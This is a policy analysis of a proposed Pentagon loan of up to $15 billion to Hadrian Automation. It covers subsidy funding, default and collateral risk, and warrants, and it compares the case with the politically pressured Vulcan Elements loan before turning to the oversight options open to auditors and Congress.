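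Hadrian's rate could well be higher than OSC's average. The Department of War told Congress that many companies in these supply chains are still at the growth stage and are likely to need subsidy rates above 10 percent. At 15 percent, the government would have to set aside $2.25 billion for Hadrian.

OSC may not have that much. The 2025 budget law lets it make up to $100 billion of loans for technologies outside critical minerals but provides only $1 billion to subsidize them, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. OSC could lend the full $100 billion only if the subsidy averaged no more than 1 percent of the loans. At 10 percent, the money would run out after $10 billion of loans, less than the Hadrian loan alone. OSC's director, David Lorch, has put the office's lending authority at "over $210 billion," according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic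 Capital Expanding, Focusing On Loans*, but that authority is of little use without enough money for the subsidies.

The budget office had planned to release about $1.1 billion of the 2025 law's subsidy money to OSC gradually, between 2027 and 2029, but then made all of it available early. That brought the total for direct loans to $1.48 billion, according to OpenOMB's *Defense Industrial Base Investment Credit Program*, a copy of the budget office's spending approval. About $480 million of this came from the separate fund for critical minerals. OSC also gets smaller yearly appropriations, including $97.8 million for 2026, which the Congressional Research Service says can subsidize up to $4.4 billion of loans.

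If Hadrian's loan had to fit within the $1 billion for other technologies, its subsidy rate could be no higher than 6.7 percent, even if no other company had used any of the fund. A low rate is possible. OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account* lists eight OSC loans worth about $4.1 billion in total, along with $38.7 million of "negative subsidy." A negative subsidy means the government expects a loan to bring in more than it costs, usually because the borrower pays enough interest and fees. But a startup that is still building its factories would find it hard to pay high interest.

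The Pentagon has asked for another $20 billion of subsidy for fiscal 2027, which would support about $200 billion of loans at a 10 percent subsidy rate. OSC could then easily afford a loan to Hadrian. The request relies on budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026) connects it to a second party-line bill. If Republicans don't provide the money before they lose control of Congress in January, Democrats probably won't be eager to provide it.

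The circular repayment problem can also affect the subsidy estimate. An analyst who expects the Pentagon to keep buying from Hadrian will reasonably assume a lower chance of default. The more the Pentagon and Hadrian depend on each other, the cheaper the loan looks, because some of its cost has moved to the budget for parts. A fair review would estimate repayment once with the expected Pentagon orders and once with far fewer.

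### Why one big loan is riskier than many small ones

An average predicts losses best when there are many loans. The budget office assumes that OSC's loans average $250 million, so $15 billion would normally be spread over 60 loans. If each had a 20 percent chance of default, about 12 would fail, and if the failures were unrelated, the number would usually be between 9 and 15. With half the money recovered, losses would be roughly $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion, so a $1.5 billion reserve would be about right.

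With Hadrian, the loss in the same example is either zero or $7.5 billion, so the reserve would be either $1.5 billion too large or $6 billion too small. Twelve factories are somewhat safer than one, because a few could fail while the others kept paying. But they would share management, software and a main customer, so they would tend to have problems at the same time.

The budget office expects OSC's loans to get bigger. In its estimates for the requested expansion, it assumes an average loan of $4 billion. Lorch has said OSC mainly wants to make loans of $1 billion to $5 billion, so Hadrian's $15 billion loan would be three times the top of that range.

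Hadrian's shareholders, including 1789 Capital, would normally lose no more than they had invested. Taxpayers would bear any loss that the collateral and any guarantors didn't cover. Agencies revise their loss estimates each year. If the expected loss grows, federal credit law provides the extra money automatically, so Congress would not vote again on whether to cover the $6 billion.

### Collateral, private money and the other lenders

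Faturechi and Davis don't name the "long-standing guidance" that worried the former officials. It probably includes the budget office's Circular A-129, which sets the general rules for federal lending. Under the circular, agencies should check that borrowers can repay and make sure business borrowers have substantial money of their own at risk. Loans should end before the assets they paid for wear out, and other creditors should not rank ahead of the government after a default.

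Hadrian would have trouble meeting the requirement to put in its own money. Even if it contributed every dollar it has ever raised, that would cover only about 12 percent of the combined cost. The rule on asset life also limits how long OSC could spread out the payments. Buildings can last 50 years, but a machine tool that runs most of the day may need replacing after 15 or 20, so with a 30-year loan Hadrian could still be paying for mills it had scrapped.

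The collateral would be mainly the factories, and their value after a default would depend on who could use them. In the earlier example, the government recovers half of its money. If it recovered only a quarter, the expected loss would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion. The Pentagon could get more value from the factories than a bank could, because it wants their output and could bring in another manufacturer to run them.

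A new operator would need Hadrian's software, Opus, so the loan agreement should give the Pentagon the right to use it after a default, along with the passwords and technical records. General Dynamics found at Mesquite that a machine is worth little to an owner who can't fully control it.

Other lenders could reduce what the Pentagon recovers. The law bars OSC's loans from ranking behind other claims in a bankruptcy, though the director can waive this rule to reduce the risk to repayment. Even a loan that ranks equally with others may not have first claim on a particular machine, and the private lenders behind Hadrian's $360 million line of credit may well have taken the equipment it pays for as security.

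The credit line is 2.4 percent of $15 billion, so it wouldn't use up much of the collateral, but the equipment it pays for could be among the easiest to resell. OSC could avoid a dispute over collateral by having Hadrian put the new factories in a separate company and taking first claim on everything in it, as project lenders often do. Hadrian would also need to guarantee the debt. Otherwise, it would have no obligation to use its existing factories to help repay the loan if the new ones failed.

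Private investors can share more of the risk by paying for part of the project. On November 4, 2026, OSC announced a conditional loan of $150 million to LeoLabs, which tracks objects in orbit by radar. Private co-investors are to match the loan "dollar-for-dollar," for a total of $300 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan With LeoLabs* (2026).

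How well this protects the Pentagon depends on what the private investors get for their money. Suppose LeoLabs failed and its assets sold for $150 million. If the private investors had bought shares, OSC would recover its whole loan. If they had made a second loan with an equal claim, OSC would recover only $75 million, half its loan. The announcement calls the private money "co-investment," which could mean shares or a loan.

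OSC has applied the law's 80 percent rule to whole industries rather than single projects, so any matching-funds requirement for Hadrian would have to be a condition of the loan itself.

Hadrian and its partners may be unable to raise a full $15 billion match. A smaller match would still be useful if the private money bought shares and Hadrian had to spend it first, as in the Navy's submarine deal. If the August investors refused to put in more money on those terms, the Pentagon would learn something important before lending anything.

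### Warrants and the dispute over equity

OSC now typically asks borrowers for warrants as well as repayment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Under the Biden administration it asked only for repayment with interest, at below-market rates. Warrants would give the public a share of any gain, but they protect poorly against default because they pay off when the company does well.

Suppose the Pentagon received warrants to buy 7.5 percent of Hadrian at August's share price. That percentage is the most it could get from Wolfspeed. If Hadrian tripled in value, the warrants would be worth about $1.2 billion. If Hadrian defaulted, they would be worth nothing, and the Pentagon would lose the $7.5 billion from the earlier example. Even if Hadrian tripled in value every time it avoided default, the warrants would bring in $0.9 billion on average, less than the average loss of $1.5 billion.

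Warrants could also tie the Pentagon and Hadrian even more closely together. As a potential shareholder, the Pentagon would gain when Hadrian won contracts, including those from the Pentagon itself. The Congressional Research Service lists the risk of politicization and of preferential treatment for companies the government partly owns among the disadvantages of government stakes.

OSC's authority to take such stakes is disputed. A House version of last year's defense policy bill would have let it acquire equity, but Congress did not enact the proposal. In *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power*, Mueller (2026) cites a person familiar with the process, who said that by declining to pass such proposals, Congress had conveyed that OSC lacked the authority. Mueller quotes no official ruling on the point.

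A failed proposal is weak evidence of what existing law means, since bills fail for many reasons and some only spell out a power an agency already has. The wording of OSC's law is a better argument against equity, because it defines the help OSC can give as loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance, and doesn't mention buying shares.

The administration has a legal opinion supporting its position. Mueller (2026), in *‘This pushes the boundaries’*, reported that the White House helped the Pentagon explain the legality of stakes in more than half a dozen companies. For warrants that come with a loan, the Pentagon could cite the provision allowing "such other terms and conditions" as the defense secretary considers appropriate. The provision fits warrants better than outright share purchases, but it would be odd for Congress to authorize government ownership of companies through a general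 phrase about loan terms.

A Senate panel has proposed an oversight board, required briefings and limits on the Pentagon's direct equity investments, according to Defense One. Clear rules would help, but OSC can already judge whether Hadrian can repay. It can do so with the warrants valued at zero, and ask for more collateral or more private money if the loan looks too risky without them.

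## Whether the doubts can affect the decision

Staff at OSC can slow, change or recommend against a loan, but they can't refuse it. The office's director, David Lorch, would have to sign off on a loan to Hadrian, according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation*.

If Lorch shared the staff's doubts about hiring, he could add conditions to the loan, such as withholding money for later factories until the early ones were running. He could also lend less. Three factories at the average of $1.25 billion each would cost $3.75 billion, within the $1 billion to $5 billion range he has said he prefers.

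He could refuse the loan altogether, and OSC does turn companies down. According to Faturechi's May 2026 ProPublica investigation of the office's lending, Defense Department records include a rejection of Patriot Critical Minerals, a Nevada tungsten company. The records gave no reason, so they don't show whether staff doubts were decisive.

Lorch could also read the concerns and approve the full loan anyway. That wouldn't necessarily be improper, because reviewers tend to be cautious and a director might reasonably decide the Pentagon needs munitions badly enough to accept a risk a bank would not. But it would be improper to approve the loan because of who Hadrian's investors are.

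Written doubts can influence a director who disagrees with them. If Hadrian defaulted, investigators would ask why he lent $15 billion after his staff had warned him about hiring. This gives him a reason to add protections, but also to discourage staff from putting doubts in writing.

Pentagon officials found problems at ReElement after they had announced its loan, when backing out would be embarrassing. Staff raised their concerns about Hadrian before any announcement, so Lorch can still act on them fairly easily.

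### The Vulcan Elements loan

The best-documented case of White House pressure on an OSC review is the loan to Vulcan Elements, a North Carolina magnet maker that a Harvard Business School student launched in 2023. Vulcan had raised less than $10 million when it opened its first plant in March 2025. That August it announced $65 million from investors, including 1789 Capital. Neither company disclosed the size of 1789's stake.

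In September or October, OSC staff learned that the White House wanted Vulcan to get a loan. Using interviews and Defense Department records, Faturechi traced the request to Peter Navarro, President Trump's senior counselor for trade and manufacturing. OSC was considering dozens of companies at the time, and a Pentagon official said Vulcan's was the only deal a top presidential aide had initiated.

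It is unclear whether Navarro's request reached the office as an order or a recommendation, but staff treated it as urgent. "The call came from the White House: We have to get this done," said a person who worked on the deal. Staff worked late into the night and finished in weeks what usually takes many months.

In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a conditional $620 million loan to Vulcan, along with the $80 million for Vulcan's partner, ReElement. The office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the Vulcan loan was the largest OSC had ever awarded. The Commerce Department was to add $50 million in incentives, and the government would take its $50 million stake.

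Vulcan then had fewer than 50 employees and planned to hire hundreds more. Its loan came to more than $12 million per existing employee, so OSC was willing to bet heavily on a tiny company's ability to grow. The Hadrian loan would come to about $21 million for each of the 700 people the company had in August.

The deal was very good for Vulcan's investors. Estimates of the company's value rose from about $200 million, around the time 1789 first invested, to about $2 billion. Before dilution from new shares, $1 million of stock bought at the lower price would be worth about $10 million on paper.

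When the loan was announced, Vulcan's founder told reporters that politics had played no part in it, though the company didn't answer Faturechi's later questions. A spokesperson for Trump Jr. said he had not spoken to Navarro about Vulcan and "has no knowledge about how this deal came together." 1789 said it had no role in the loan and did not learn of it before the public did. The Pentagon said no company receives preferential treatment and that it balances "lightning speed with rigorous diligence."

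Navarro called the story "fake news on steroids" on X. When a group of Democratic lawmakers wrote to the White House about it, he told ProPublica that their allegations were a "staggering level of hyperbole" but did not elaborate.

These denials are mostly about Trump Jr., and Faturechi did not report that Trump Jr. had asked for the loan. Only Navarro disputed the story about the White House's request, but he didn't identify an error. The White House's statement named Navarro among the officials working with the Pentagon on critical minerals. The evidence that the White House hurried the loan is fairly strong because it comes from records and from people at the Pentagon, though those people are unnamed.

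The evidence that Trump Jr. was the reason is much weaker. He and Navarro are friends. Trump Jr. visited Navarro in prison and hosted him on his streaming show a week before the Pentagon announced the deal. But Navarro also had an ordinary policy motive, because China had restricted exports of some rare-earth metals and he often spoke publicly about the danger of depending on those exports. That would explain his interest in a magnet maker, but not why he chose this one.

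The known effect of the White House's request was to give staff less time to review the Vulcan loan. Faturechi's reporting doesn't show that they opposed the loan or that anyone overruled them. In three weeks, a reviewer can read a company's projections but may not have time to test them with customers and outside engineers. With a slower review, staff might also have caught ReElement's problems before the announcement, although it isn't clear that they reviewed that company as quickly as they reviewed Vulcan.

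### How the Hadrian proposal compares

| | Vulcan Elements | Hadrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 Capital's investments | August 2025 | July 2025 and August 2026 |
| Size of 1789's stake | Undisclosed | Undisclosed minority stake |
| Who made the request | Navarro, according to Faturechi | Hadrian, according to a White House official |
| Amount | $620 million | $15 billion, disputed |
| Loan compared with earlier valuation | Two or three times | 1.9 times |
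| Length of staff review | Weeks | Unknown |
| Stage reached | Conditional commitment | Early talks |

Vulcan's loan was three times the company's estimated value of $200 million, though the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) put it at twice the company's value. Either way, OSC had already been willing to lend a startup more than investors thought it was worth.

Trump Jr. joined 1789 Capital as a partner after his father won the 2024 election. Faisal says the firm first invested in Hadrian in July 2025, well before the company's big Navy contract. Faturechi and Davis report that Hadrian said its August 2026 funding round included "major participation by 1789 Capital."

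At August's valuation of $7.87 billion, 1 percent of Hadrian would be worth about $79 million and 5 percent about $394 million. If the loan doubled the company's value, the value of 1789's stake would also roughly double on paper. Trump Jr.'s part of that gain would depend on his share of 1789's profits.

Chris Power, Hadrian's chief executive, gave nearly half a million dollars to Republican groups in July, according to campaign filings cited by Raw Story. Federal law bars companies with federal contracts from donating to parties and candidates, but their executives can give their own money. The donations are weak evidence of anything improper, because rich executives often give to the party in power, especially a few months before an election, and the coverage reports no connection between the donations and the loan.

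The coverage does not say when Hadrian first proposed the loan. That date would help in judging both the donations and 1789's second investment. If Hadrian proposed it in the spring, Power was donating while he had a very large request pending, and the August investors may have known about the request. Neither would be true if the proposal came in September. There is no evidence that 1789 knew of a proposed loan when it invested.

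Raw Story reports that, according to a White House official, Hadrian made the first approach. If so, the proposal began in a much more ordinary way than Vulcan's. But the administration has an obvious interest in keeping its distance, and the official's statement concerns only who asked first. Someone at the White House could still have supported the request afterward.

ProPublica asked the Pentagon whether the White House, Trump Jr. or 1789 had lobbied for the loan. The Pentagon replied that political connections and investors "play absolutely no role" in its funding decisions, according to Kimmins. It had used the same sentence about Vulcan six months earlier, so the reply contains little information specific to Hadrian.

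1789 said it does not get involved in government contracts that its companies seek. Trump Jr.'s lawyer, Alan Garten, said Trump Jr. had nothing to do with the government considering Hadrian for contracts and takes no part in running the company, Kimmins reports.

1789 also told ProPublica that its strategy is to invest in companies that are "rebuilding domestic industrial capacity." A firm with that strategy will own shares in companies that win Pentagon money even if nobody does it a favor, so a long list of awards to its companies is weaker evidence of influence than one request from a White House aide.

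As of early December 2026, no published report shows that anyone has overruled or rushed the staff reviewing Hadrian. The staff had enough time and freedom to write down several concerns, which is mildly reassuring. But Faturechi's account of the pressure over Vulcan appeared about six months after the Pentagon announced that loan, so any similar pressure over Hadrian might not be public yet.

### The inspector general's audit

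On November 20, 2026, four days before the Hadrian story, the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, announced an audit of how the department makes awards. According to the announcement, which Dewey quotes, the audit will test whether the process complied with the law, and specifically the "controls for preventing improper influence and safeguarding nonpublic information."

The auditors will examine only a sample of awards. They plan to include contracts, loans and equity investments from every military service, prioritize large awards, and cover industries such as rare-earth minerals, drones and rocketry. Vulcan's loan closely fits these criteria. Hadrian's loan doesn't exist yet, so the auditors could include it only if the Pentagon signed it before they finished choosing the sample. They could also pick Hadrian's $900 million Navy contract, which is large enough.

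In August, Democratic lawmakers had asked the inspector general for a narrower review, covering Defense Department contracts with companies affiliated with Donald Trump Jr. and his brother Eric, according to *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026). The Washington Post had found that 15 companies with investment from the brothers had received $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans, mostly during their father's second term. The audit may be a response to that request, but the passages Dewey quotes don't mention the Trump family.

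Auditors can demand the department's internal records, so they could read the staff's concerns about Hadrian in full and see what Lorch did with them. They can also subpoena documents from companies. They can't cancel or forbid a loan. They publish findings and recommendations, and the Pentagon decides what to do about them.

The inspector general has had trouble getting information about the White House before, when examining a huge cloud-computing contract called JEDI during Trump's first term. The administration asserted a "presidential communications privilege," and Pentagon lawyers told officials not to discuss conversations with the White House, Federal News Network reported. The inspector general concluded that White House pressure did not appear to have influenced the officials who chose the winner, but couldn't say definitively what had happened higher up. The administration could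 use the same privilege to conceal a call like the one in the Vulcan case.

The audit will probably also finish too late. The Department of Defense Inspector General announced an audit of low-price contract awards on December 13, 2023, in *Project Announcement* (2023), and published the results almost 16 months later in *Audit of Department of Defense Lowest Price Technically Acceptable Contract Awards* (2025). At that pace, the new audit would end in March 2028. One earlier audit on a different subject is only a rough guide, but the Pentagon could approve a Hadrian loan and pay out much of it in half that time.

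In the meantime, the audit may still make officials more careful. Officials who know that auditors are checking for improper influence have good reason to let the staff finish their review and to record who called.

### What Congress can do before and after January

Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Hadrian on November 23. He also wrote to the vaping company Juul, the prediction market Polymarket and the online gun seller GrabAGun. He asked for two years of their communications with 1789 Capital, according to Focal News' *Raskin Widens Probe Into Trump Jr.'s Venture Fund* (2026). PBS News' *Rep. Raskin expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm* (2026) describes all four as getting money from 1789 before they benefited from federal contracts or policies.

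Raskin sent the letters the day before the loan became public. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' announcement, *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies* (2026), mentions $1 billion of federal spending, close to the $980 million total of Hadrian's Navy and Army awards. So he was probably thinking mainly of money the company had already won. His request should still cover the loan if Hadrian discussed it with 1789, because he wants to know how much the companies "benefited, or stand to benefit" from government decisions.

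For now, Hadrian can ignore Raskin because he is in the minority and can't issue a subpoena on his own. *1789 Capital Rejects Jamie Raskin Inquiry on Donald Trump Jr* (Turner, 2026) reports that the firm rejected his earlier request for records about its investments and its contacts with the administration. House Democrats also tried to subpoena Trump Jr. to testify about Vulcan, but Republicans blocked them. When Democratic senators asked the Pentagon how it had chosen Vulcan, it replied by describing its rules on employees' financial conflicts.

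Raskin should have much more power in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and he is expected to become chairman. His committee could then subpoena documents from Hadrian and 1789 and require their executives to testify. The committees that oversee the Pentagon could demand the staff's memos and call Lorch to a public hearing.

Subpoenas can be hard to enforce. Navarro went to prison for defying one from the House committee that investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute the cases the House refers to it, and under President Trump it may well decline to prosecute the president's allies. The House could sue instead, but that can take years. Hadrian is more likely than the White House to cooperate, because it needs money from Congress for its future contracts.

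Even a successful subpoena would only give Congress information. No single committee can veto a loan, so Congress would have to pass a law to forbid this one. If Trump vetoed that law, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. The Pentagon also doesn't have to notify Congress before it lends.

The administration could also act before the new Congress arrives. Vulcan's review took only weeks, so OSC might be able to announce a conditional commitment to Hadrian by early January. Closing the loan and paying out the money by then would be harder, as ReElement was still waiting about six months after its announcement. Democrats would probably have time to hold hearings after a commitment but before the first payment, while the Pentagon could still change the terms or withdraw.

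Congress has more power over the money that OSC must set aside for losses. The $1 billion fund for technologies outside critical minerals would cover a default risk of about 13 percent on a $15 billion loan. This estimate ignores interest and fees and assumes the government would expect to recover half of the loan after a default. If the risk were higher, OSC might have to ask a Democratic Congress for the difference.

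The staff's doubts could limit the loan even if they don't persuade Lorch. An analyst who believed that Hadrian would struggle to hire should estimate a higher chance of default, which could make the full $15 billion unaffordable. But the White House budget office has to evaluate that estimate, so a president who wanted the loan could press for a lower one.
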